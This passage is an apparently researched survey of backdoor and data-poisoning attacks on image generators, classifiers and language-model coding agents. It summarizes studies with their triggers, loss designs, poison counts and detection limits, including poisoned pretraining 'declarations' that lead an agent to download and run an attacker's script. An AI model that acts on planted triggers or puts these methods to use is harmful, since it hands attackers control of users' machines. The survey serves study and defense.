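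| Dataset and poison rate | Marked share in training, target caption only | Generated: wrong object, marked | Generated: right object, marked | Generated: all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

On ImageNette, the share of generated images that show the wrong object stays fairly close to the share in the training data. Most of the amplification comes from generated images that show the correct object but also contain the trigger.

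One likely contributor is guidance, a standard way of making pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the software computes one noise prediction with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = without + s · (with − without)

If the model predicts 0.3 for a pixel with the prompt and 0.2 without it, a guidance scale s of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 · (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.7. The square appears in training only with the target caption, so guidance should exaggerate it along with the other distinctive features of garbage trucks. Pan and colleagues found more pictures containing the trigger at higher guidance settings, although the poison rate had a larger effect.

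The poison rate also affects what the marked pictures show. Most showed the right object at 1%, but most showed the wrong one at 5% and above. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition, but they tested only 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, which is too few points to tell a sharp threshold from a gradual change. A gradual change would not be surprising, because at 1% only about 8% of the pictures under the target caption are false, so the model still learns mostly to draw garbage trucks. A defender who checks whether pictures match their prompts will therefore find few mismatches at low poison rates.

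The square is an output mark, not a secret trigger. It appears when someone types the ordinary prompt for a garbage truck, so the attacker can't choose when it appears. At a 10% poisoning rate, a tester who generates three garbage trucks has a 98% chance of seeing at least one square, and the extra marks also help software that looks for poisoned data. But the tester has to know to ask for garbage trucks. FID on other prompts doesn't reveal the poisoning, since it was 22.88 for the poisoned model and 22.91 for a clean one.

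### Secret triggers in the prompt

To keep the behavior hidden, an attacker has to tie it to something that ordinary users will not type. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023) did this with BadT2I, a method described in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*. They assume that the attacker controls the training as well as the data, either as a contractor or as the publisher of a finished model. Their usual trigger was an invisible character at the start of the prompt, which could make Stable Diffusion add a small picture to the top left corner of the image, replace one object with another, or change the style of the whole image.

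To turn dogs into cats, Zhai and colleagues used 250 captioned pictures of each animal. They changed "cat" to "dog" in the cat captions and added the trigger. They then trained the network so that its noise prediction for the altered caption matched the one a clean, frozen copy made for the original caption. The dog pictures kept their captions, and for these a second term penalized any departure from the clean copy. The total loss was

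L = λ · L_backdoor + (1 − λ) · L_normal

with λ = 0.5, so both aims had equal weight.

The corner picture appeared in 88.5% to 98.8% of triggered outputs, depending on the picture. The swap from dogs to cats worked 65.8% of the time, the swap from motorbikes to bicycles worked 73% of the time, and the three styles worked 60% to 76% of the time. On ordinary prompts, FID was between 12.75 and 13.44, compared with 12.97 for the clean model. The trigger also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had not been in the training captions, so the model had apparently learned a change of meaning and not just a word substitution.

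The attack seems to work better with the altered loss but not to require it. Zhai and colleagues also planted the corner picture by adding poisoned pairs and training with the normal loss. This worked, but the copies of the picture were less accurate and FID was always worse. When they used this method with a phrase made of common words instead of the invisible character, prompts that contained only part of the phrase sometimes produced the corner picture too. They fixed this by training the model to ignore the phrase when it was incomplete or misplaced.

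Pan and colleagues compared BadT2I, which requires control of the training loss, with their own method, which uses only mislabeled data. They tested both on the same 500 pictures, with a cat and a corner mark as the joint target. With half of the pictures poisoned, the mark appeared on 87.6% of outputs with BadT2I and 76% with mislabeled data alone. At a 10% poison rate, the figures were 38.4% and 24.8%. Controlling the loss made the attack stronger, but mislabeled data alone produced much of the effect.

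If a firm downloads a backdoored model and trains it further on its own pictures, the backdoor may survive. In BadT2I, the picture that the backdoor added to the corner of generated images was still close to the attacker's original after 10,000 more steps of ordinary training.

### The text encoder and other shortcuts

An attacker can also plant a trigger by changing only the text encoder and leaving the image generator untouched, as Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) did in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They made two copies of a clean encoder and trained one to match the other's output on prompts without the trigger. When a prompt contained the trigger, the trained copy instead had to produce the output that the clean copy gave for a prompt of the attacker's choice.

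The rest of the model then works correctly, but on the wrong input. If the user asks for a boat on a lake, the image-generating network may receive the numbers for a portrait of the singer Rick Astley. The attacker needs only a collection of English sentences, not pictures. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics processor, with 64 triggered sentences in each of 100 training steps. Struppek and colleagues planted up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, with some side effects on its other behavior.

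Their preferred trigger was a letter from another alphabet that looks the same as a Latin one. A filter for foreign characters would catch it, but they note that the filter would probably miss an acronym or emoji used as a trigger. They also suggest that a malicious online tool could add the letter without the user's knowledge, since people use such tools to reword prompts and get better pictures.

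Someone who only supplies captioned pictures usually can't carry out this attack, because training usually leaves the text encoder unchanged. Pan and colleagues, for example, trained only the denoising network of Stable Diffusion, and Struppek and colleagues say that applications usually use the encoder without changing it. So if a downloaded model is supposed to contain a well-known public encoder, the user can easily check for tampering by comparing the file with the original publisher's copy.

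In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used personalization, which teaches a model one new thing from a handful of pictures, to plant triggers. A dog owner might use personalization to link an invented word to photographs of a particular dog. Huang and colleagues used pictures that did not match the words. In one example, the phrase "beautiful car" produced a picture of a Chow Chow dog. The attacker runs this short training and then publishes the model.

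This attack has two versions. The first adds an entry to the text encoder's dictionary and learns the numbers that represent it. The entry is used only when the prompt contains the trigger, so the model's normal behavior hardly changes. The second keeps the existing dictionary and retrains the image-generating network. If the trigger phrase contains the word "dog" and the target is a car, the network's earlier training on dogs conflicts with the new pictures, so it sometimes produces a dog and sometimes a car. The first version is more reliable, but it leaves an extra dictionary entry that defenders can look for.

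These attacks have different measures of success, and Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single success rate could describe theirs. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them on the same task, making Stable Diffusion replace a dog with a cat. The AI model GPT-4o answered questions about the resulting pictures to judge whether the cat was there and how many of the prompt's other details still appeared. The comparison also includes EvilEdit, the attack that edits weights directly.

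| Attack | What the attacker controls | Examples used | Cat present | Other details kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text encoder, after Struppek and colleagues | Training of the encoder | 25,600 sentences | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| BadT2I, after Zhai and colleagues | Loss and training | 500 captioned pictures | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| New dictionary entry, after Huang and colleagues | Personalization | 6 pictures | 88.7% | 30.3% |
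| Existing dictionary, after Huang and colleagues | Personalization | 6 pictures | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| EvilEdit | Weights | None | 61.1% | 85.3% |

The attacks that produced the most cats also left most of the prompt's other details out of the image. Someone who asks for a dog asleep in an umbrella and gets a cat with no umbrella will probably notice. The text encoder attack preserves the least because this version is designed to replace the whole prompt.

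The measured success rate also depends heavily on what judges the images. Zhai and colleagues measured 65.8% for the same swap with a classifier they had trained for the task. Lin and colleagues measured 40.3% with GPT-4o as the judge and 24.8% with a standard image classifier. For turning pictures black and white, the benchmark rate was higher than the original, at 91.3% compared with 75.7%. Comparing success rates from different papers is therefore a poor way to tell which attack is more dangerous.

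Lin and colleagues also re-tested mislabeled data with ordinary training, using 850 poisoned pictures and more complex prompts than Pan and colleagues had. Only 34.1% of the outputs had the mark. Lin and colleagues conclude that this sort of poisoning is less effective in practice. The test doesn't really settle that, because the model had become so bad at everything that nobody would have released it. Its FID was 105, and on clean prompts it got only 19% of the requested details right, compared with 85% for the BadT2I model. Perhaps training on short, repetitive captions had damaged it.

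### A trigger made of ordinary, accurate captions

Mislabeled pictures can be detected by comparing them with their labels. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, avoided this risk with a data-only attack in which every caption is accurate.

In one attack scenario, the attacker owns the copyright in a picture and hopes to sue a company whose model reproduces it. A careful company would keep the picture out of its training data, so the attacker supplies new pictures that each contain one piece of it, in different surroundings and with a caption that describes the piece. For a hypothetical painting of a red fox with a striped umbrella on a pier, some of the new pictures would contain the fox and others the umbrella. The model learns each piece separately. The trigger is a prompt that names all the pieces, and the model then generates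 something very close to the original.

Wang and colleagues state this as two conditions. Let F be a similarity score from software that detects copied pictures, and x* the protected picture. Then the attack needs

F(generated picture, x*) > δ and F(any poisoned picture, x*) < τ

They treat a similarity score above 0.5 as a sign of infringement. To hide the poisoned pictures, they cap each one's similarity to the painting at τ, which they set no higher than the score of the most similar picture in the clean data. A company that searches its dataset for near-copies of the painting would therefore find clean pictures before the poisoned ones. Filtering out pictures with unsuitable captions would not help either, and the trigger is plain English with no strange characters.

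The attack worked with 0.20% of the training pairs poisoned, equivalent to 100 pairs in a set of 50,000, and without the attacker controlling the training. Among five versions of Stable Diffusion, the more advanced ones reproduced the picture after fewer training steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to abilities that also make the models useful: they can memorize what a phrase refers to and combine several things in one scene. A company therefore can't expect to avoid the problem by switching to a better model.

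The low poison rate is less alarming than it looks beside the success rates in the table, because Wang and colleagues let the attacker choose a picture that is easy to split into parts and try many prompts. One good copy may be enough for a lawsuit, but an attacker who needs the trigger to work nearly every time faces a harder task. The 0.20% is also a share of the data used to further train an existing model, which is usually a much smaller set than the billions of pairs used to train the original. Even so, the experiment shows that a data supplier can plant a prompt trigger in a text-to-image model without mislabeling anything.

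### Poisoning without a trigger

Some attackers corrupt the meaning of ordinary words instead of planting a secret trigger. Nightshade, which Shawn Shan and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant for artists who want to discourage companies from taking their work without permission. It slightly alters pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning of a word and might, for example, produce cats when asked for a dog. To a person, the pictures still match their captions. Shan and colleagues found that fewer than 100 of them could corrupt a prompt in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. Such a small number can matter because relatively few of the billions of pictures a model can learn from concern any one subject.

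Everyone who types the poisoned word gets the bad result. This serves the artists' aim of making unauthorized training costly, and it also lets a company discover the damage by testing the word.

Silent Branding, a 2025 attack by Sangwon Jang and colleagues, makes a model add a logo to its pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention it. The researchers blended the logo into training pictures so that it looked like a natural part of the scene. The attack uses no trigger because an advertiser would want the logo to appear as often as possible. A reviewer can find the logo without any special input, but has to recognize that it's odd for the same brand to appear on so many coffee cups.

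### Generators that pass a backdoor on

A mark is most useful to an attacker when nobody looks at the generated pictures. Companies increasingly use generators to make extra training data for image classifiers. A classifier trained on marked pictures can learn the mark as a trigger because it takes pictures as input.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* describes an attacker who publishes an image generator trained on correctly captioned pictures in which one class, such as golf balls, always carries a faint pattern. A customer then trains a classifier on equal numbers of real pictures and labeled pictures from the generator. The classifier learns to associate the pattern with golf balls, so the attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of something else to get it classified as a golf ball.

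The main test used ten classes of small color photographs. The target class was a tenth of the classifier's training data, and half of that class's pictures came from the generator, so marked pictures made up 5% of the data. When the mark was a pattern of faint stripes, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 99.6% of striped test pictures, compared with 96.8% when striped pictures went directly into its training data. Four other patterns introduced through the generator worked 63% to 80% of the time. When only half of the target-class pictures used to train the generator were marked, the stripes still worked 76% of the time, but one of the other patterns fell to 14%.

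The classifier with the striped backdoor was 94.2% accurate on clean pictures, compared with 93.8% for one trained without generated data, so the customer would have been satisfied with the purchase.

The researchers trained these generators from scratch, which takes a lot of compute at higher resolutions. When they instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on poisoned pictures, with nothing else changed, the attack succeeded only 2.5% of the time. FID was also very poor, at 79 compared with 23 for a clean model, and the pattern leaked into pictures of other classes. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, which blurs fine patterns, and the denoising tends to smooth away what is left. Pan and colleagues did not have this trouble with their black-and-white square, so the problem seems specific to faint, detailed marks.

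To get around it, the researchers designed a pattern that survives blurring and rewrote the loss to keep the other classes clean. The success rate rose to 46.5%, and to 63.7% for the stripes. But in these tests they made the pattern stronger in the test pictures than in training, 2.5 times as strong for the blur-resistant one.

Pan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the output of their poisoned generator and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. With 1% of the original ImageNette data poisoned, a classifier trained directly on that data gave the attacker's chosen label to images with the square 87% of the time, while one trained on generated pictures did so less than 1% of the time. They suggest using a generator to clean up suspect data. The two findings are consistent given the different amounts of poison. At 1%, few of the generated pictures have the square and most of those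 show the right object, whereas in the Data-Chain experiments the pattern was on all or half of the target class. When Pan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data, the rate for the classifier trained on generated pictures rose to 56%. The method is therefore risky for a defender who does not know the poison rate.

*TEMPO-Diffusion* describes another way to attack classifiers. The attacker controls the training of a generator that takes a class label instead of a written prompt, and plants a trigger in the noise. Ordinary random noise sometimes activates this trigger, so the attacker doesn't need access to the customer's machine. On German road signs, a 4-by-4-pixel trigger was activated in about 15% of pictures of the chosen class, compared with 1% for an 8-by-8-pixel trigger.

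The altered code trains the model to produce a marked picture when the trigger is present, but only for the chosen class. For every other class, it trains the model to generate normally even with the trigger. The code also limits the trigger to certain denoising steps. Triggers early or midway through generation worked, while those near the end mostly failed, presumably because the picture is almost finished by then. In the main tests with the original sampler, between 2.7% and 28.5% of pictures of the chosen class had a magenta square, compared with at most 0.3% of pictures of other classes.

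The researchers then trained classifiers entirely on generated pictures. In one version of the attack, the marked pictures show the class the customer asked for, so their labels are correct. In another, they show any other class, so their labels are false. The table gives the share of test pictures marked with the square that the classifier put in the attacker's class.

| Test pictures | Correct labels, original sampler | Correct labels, faster sampler | False labels, original sampler | False labels, faster sampler |
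|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small color photographs | 96.5% | 49.2% | 95.0% | 69.4% |
| German road signs | 28.4% | 17.6% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| US and Canadian road signs | 64.4% | 28.6% | 86.9% | 96.5% |

False labels usually made the attack much stronger, but an inspector could find them. A third version was meant to make the classifier mislabel only one kind of sign. The researchers concede that it does not yet work as intended, because the square also misled the classifier about other signs.

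They chose magenta so that software could count the squares easily, but a real attacker would pick something less conspicuous. Customers who buy a generator to avoid collecting and labeling pictures by hand may not want to inspect its output manually. When the labels are correct, checking that each picture shows the right sign is not enough. Inspectors also have to look for details that recur in one class but not in the others.

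## How poisoned text puts a trigger into language models

A single document can hold both a trigger and the behavior that should follow it, so an attacker who supplies text doesn't need mismatched pairs like those used against image generators. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so every passage is both the expected output for the text before it and part of the input for the text after it.

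Training reduces the total

L = −Σ ln Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the model gives the attacker's chosen token a probability of 0.001 after the trigger, that token adds −ln 0.001 = 6.9 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5, it would add only 0.7. Standard training code raises the probability to reduce the loss, so the attacker doesn't need to tamper with the code. If the trigger is rare enough, no clean document contains it, so none trains the model to produce a different continuation. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a learned conditional instruction.

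### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining (the first and largest stage of training, usually on web text) assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Because larger models train on more text, this would imply that an attacker needs more poisoned documents to attack them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough regardless of model size.

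The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget, so the smallest model got about 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained three models for each setup, 72 in total.

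Souly and colleagues designed the backdoor to make the model output gibberish. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They chose this behavior partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, for example, can be measured only after further training has taught the model to refuse them.

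The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had each model continue 300 unfamiliar texts, with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

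The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The share fell more than twentyfold, but the effect stayed about the same. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after the models had seen a similar number of poisoned documents. However, we can't tell from a rise in average perplexity how often the trigger worked, because a few extremely garbled outputs can raise the average a lot.

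Souly and colleagues did measure success rates for a second behavior, switching from English to German. They resumed training a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, using data that contained between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In a related test, they took copies of the model from three points in its original training and trained each on batches containing only poison. All three copies switched language reliably after four batches, although one had already seen about four times as much clean text as another.

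Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. The comparison is a bit unfair, because concentrating the poison in a few batches seems to waste some of it. The researchers suspect that the number of separate training updates matters as well as the number of examples. Still, the figure of 250 comes from testing one behavior under one training setup, and other attacks may need more.

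The pattern also held for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the German trigger work more than 80% of the time. This was true for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. They summarized the results with a fitted formula,

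success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to the formula, an 80% success rate takes 32 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and 37 when n is 100,000. Both numbers are lower than in the actual tests, so the fit is rough, but it shows how little the clean data matters. A hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the poison required by about a sixth. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more. Lowering it from the highest setting tested to the lowest raised the number from 20 to 90.

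The researchers did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a small simulation of that training, most of the German backdoor disappeared.

### From gibberish to commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that included researchers from UC Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic, studied that question with a more dangerous behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents, which are language models connected to software that carries out their outputs, in this case as terminal commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. Because the attacker can change the script at any time, a single command memorized by the model gives them lasting control over what happens on the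 victim's machine.

The models use the Qwen3 design, an open architecture from Alibaba, and have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each was trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. All later training was clean and consisted of about 144,000 worked examples, then about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. The imagined attacker can only add text to the pretraining data and doesn't know how the developer will later format conversations.

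Hu and colleagues wrote the poison as demonstrations and as declarations. Demonstrations were mock conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking technical documents, such as changelogs and forum answers, which stated that the trigger called for the command. Declarations worked far better. For the largest model and the more effective trigger, they succeeded 92.7% of the time, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations. The researchers suggest that clean training on conversations overwrites a learned way of replying but doesn't correct false information the model has learned. If so, an attacker doesn't have to imitate the conversations in which the backdoor will operate.

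The study also compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's own computers. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that had not appeared in the poisoned text.

The backdoor was hard to see right after pretraining. With the path trigger, its success rate in the largest model averaged 30% and ranged from 1% to 85% across three training runs. The rate rose to 92% once the model had learned the conversation format from clean examples, so a developer who tests only the raw model could miss the backdoor.

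### What the 92.7% means

Hu and colleagues gave the agent each prompt 32 times and counted a success if at least one output contained the command. They argue that this measure suits a widely used agent, since the attacker gets many attempts and needs only one to work. A user who makes one request faces a lower risk.

If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command on each try, then

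1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

which gives p = 7.9%. If the chance varies between prompts, the average has to be higher than this, because extra tries add little on prompts where the trigger nearly always works. So 92.7% implies an average rate of at least about 8% per output. The measured rate was far above this minimum, at 50.9%, with a range of 37.2% to 61.8% across the three training runs.

| Parameters | Trigger | Prompts with the command in at least 1 of 32 outputs | Outputs with the command |
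|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare characters | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare characters | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare characters | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The two figures for the largest model also show that the path trigger rarely or never worked on some prompts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing the command, practically all of them would produce it at least once in 32 tries, but 7.3% did not.

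Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from the tasks rather than the triggers. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up a system, and a command that downloads and runs a script is a fairly natural reply to such a request. For the rare characters, the researchers used everyday tasks such as listing files and deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything.

In the control tests, clean models never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of 300 terminal requests after the later training, and produced it in at most 0.06% of outputs on the everyday tasks without the rare characters. But none of these tests used a setup request with another company's path, so the reported results don't show how much of the 92.7% depends on the path and how much on the kind of request.

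Ordinary ability tests would not have raised suspicion. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a group of standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Once fully trained as agents, the poisoned models gave exactly the expected terminal command 11.5% of the time, and the clean one 11.9%. All were weak agents, so these results may not apply to the far more capable agents that people use for work.

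The attack grew stronger with model size, and Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from three small models, especially since rates for the middle-sized one ranged from 24% to 84% across three training runs.

### Does the number or the share matter?

Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents were about 200 tokens each, so 0.1% of 100 billion tokens amounts to roughly half a million documents, 2,000 times as many as in the 250-document study. In their main experiments, all three models trained on the same amount of text with the same amount of poison, so the results cannot show whether the attack needed that many documents or that large a share of the training text.

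Some smaller experiments come closer. In these, the researchers used declarations and the rare characters, and usually gave smaller models less text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Share of text | Prompts with the command in at least 1 of 32 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
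| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

The first three rows are neither about the same, as they should be if only the number of documents mattered, nor steadily falling, as they should be if only the share mattered. Each row comes from a single training run, and chance differences between runs seem to be large. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, for instance, did better here with a share of 0.025% than any of its three counterparts in the main experiments did with 0.1%. For the largest model, the smaller dose did better, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.4% is six prompts out of 1,000, so I wouldn't read anything into it.

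With 250 documents, Hu and colleagues' attack never succeeded in any of the five setups they tried. Their attack differs in several ways from the one in the earlier study by Souly and colleagues, which may explain the apparent contradiction between the results. The 250 documents held only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues' 2,500-document runs come closest to that volume of text, and they had weak results or none. A command with an exact web address is also harder to learn than gibberish, because any gibberish counts as a success. Finally, Souly and colleagues tested their attack immediately after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested theirs after three further stages of clean training.

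The two studies' findings are compatible. Souly and colleagues found that, for a simple behavior, the number of poisoned documents needed barely grows with the amount of clean text. They left open whether more complex behaviors, such as malicious actions by agents, need more poison. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that such behaviors do. To show a conflict, repeated runs would have to find that the backdoor fades as the amount of clean text grows while the behavior, model size and number of poisoned documents stay fixed. Neither team ran this test for commands.

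Whether the attack on agents depends on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned documents makes a big difference to a developer with a lot of data. For a hypothetical model trained on 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 50 million documents of the same length to reach 0.1%, but half a million would still be enough if the attack depends on the number. An attacker might be able to poison even the larger amount. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

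### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints for coding agents

Attackers can also target the later stages of training, where datasets are much smaller. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on coding agents, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how a poisoned dataset that a developer uses for further training, or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights), can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues suggest why poisoning a dataset is attractive to attackers, since a few dozen examples were enough for a simple behavior. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* also reports that the company's researchers could easily plant stealthy backdoors in agents.

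An attacker who releases a poisoned checkpoint also controls the training. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a post by the security company AISLE, describes planting the same backdoor in five open models with one small fine-tune each. Every model the author checked behaved the same way. The post also discusses triggers that are concepts rather than fixed phrases. These are harder to train because the model may learn the wrong cue, but they leave no specific string for a defender to search for.

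An attacker who controls the checkpoint may not need poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes turning an agent model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons. According to Kobie's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* (2026), Microsoft had not seen anyone edit neurons this way in a real attack, though that statement does not cover poisoned datasets.

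Real attackers have reached users of coding agents by simpler means that required no backdoor in a model. In June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's code repositories after an attacker used a stolen contributor account to plant configuration files in one of them (Kurmi, 2026, *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*). The files ran a program that collected passwords and keys when a developer opened the repository in a coding tool such as Claude Code or Cursor. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious releases of a Microsoft software package for building agents stole login credentials as soon as Python started. "Poisoned" in that headline refers to the software.

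For now, a company that uses coding agents probably faces more risk from a malicious package or repository than from poisoned training data. But the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has planted such a backdoor. An untriggered backdoor causes no incident to report, and if an agent did run a malicious command, investigators might well blame a file it had just read.

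## Why a trigger combined with poisoning is harder to detect than either alone

A backdoor causes no incidents until it is triggered, and until then it seldom shows up in tests either. For the face generator that can produce a cat, a tester can try a clean or poisoned model with ordinary or trigger noise as its starting point. Of these four combinations, only the poisoned model with trigger noise produces a cat.

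| | Ordinary noise | Noise with the eyeglasses pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Faces | No cat |
| Backdoored model | Faces | The cat |

The problem appears only when the tester has the bad model and the right input together.

Poisoning without a trigger is easier to find because it changes what the model does for everyone, as with the planted squares on garbage trucks or the false association between smiling and glasses.

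An attacker who relies on a hostile input alone has to search a clean model for a weakness, and a defender with a copy of the model can run the same search. An attacker who plants a backdoor already knows the trigger, but the defender has to find it among all possible inputs.

### Finding the trigger by chance

Rawat and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, random sampling always has some chance of exposing a backdoor. Let G be the backdoored generator and z its input. The theorem assumes that:

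- the trigger lies in the range of inputs that ordinary sampling covers, and G turns it into the target
- the target differs from every normal picture by at least some distance ε
- G is continuous, so a small enough change in the input makes only a small change in the output.

Then, for an input z drawn in the ordinary way,

Pr[G(z) is not a normal picture] > 0

A continuous generator's output can't change abruptly from the target to a normal picture. All inputs in some small region around the trigger must therefore produce outputs less than ε away from the target, none of which is a normal picture. Ordinary sampling has some chance of picking an input from that region.

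The chance that a randomly drawn input reveals the backdoor can be tiny. In an example from Rawat and colleagues, the trigger consists of d positive numbers, and its effect spreads so far that every all-positive input produces an abnormal picture. Each number is drawn from a bell curve and has a 1 in 2 chance of being positive, so the chance of drawing such an input is 2^−d. For d = 128, a common size, that is about 3 × 10^−39. A tester who generated a billion pictures a second would wait about 10^22 years, on average, for the first abnormal one.

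A competent attacker would keep the spillover much smaller than that. Rawat and colleagues expect attackers to train the generator so that its output changes sharply near the trigger, as the outputs of their own backdoored models did. Random inputs also seldom land near any particular point when the list of numbers is long. Two random lists of 100 numbers are typically about 14 units apart, although corresponding numbers usually differ by only 1 or 2.

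The theorem doesn't cover every backdoor. If the target is one of the model's normal outputs, such as a horse, the output has no gap to cross. Text also doesn't vary continuously, so a prompt one character away from the trigger may have no effect. There are about 10^15 ten-character strings made from the 32 punctuation marks on a keyboard, and trying them all at a million a second would take 36 years.

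Rawat and colleagues also tested random sampling by generating a million pictures from each of eleven backdoored models and measuring how close the nearest picture from each came to the target, a cartoon devil's face. The table gives the sum of squared differences from the target, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Model | Digits, GAN | Digits, variational autoencoder | Small color photographs, GAN |
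|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,820 | 1,757 | 1,078 |
| Two discriminators | 1,824 | – | 337 |
| Combined loss, from scratch | 882 | 1,792 | 857 |
| Combined loss, retraining | 1,814 | 1,760 | 1,069 |
| Combined loss, expansion | 1,814 | 1,757 | 1,078 |

With the trigger, these models produced copies that differed from the target by 0.003 to 2.3. None of the million pictures generated without it looked like the devil's face. For eight of the eleven models, the nearest of these pictures was about as far from the target as the clean model's nearest picture. For the other three it was 20% to 69% closer, which may be a sign of spillover. But those three generators were trained from scratch, so some of the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs.

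The test also made detection easier than it would be in practice, because it used the target picture to choose which outputs to inspect. A real buyer would have to recognize an abnormal picture among a million without knowing what to look for.

If a tester sees no bad outputs in n random samples, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 3/n)ⁿ, or about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million clean samples, the upper limit is 3 in a million with 95% confidence. A firm that draws all its own noise and generates 10 million pictures a year can expect at most about 30 bad ones.

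The limit doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker supplies. A trigger can work every time it is used and still have almost no chance of appearing in a random sample, or in a million ordinary prompts given to a language model.

### Generators have no list of labels

A classifier assigns each picture one of a fixed set of labels, and a backdoor usually makes it give the same label to every picture containing the trigger. A defender can therefore run one search per label, looking for a small change that makes the classifier give that label to pictures of every other kind.

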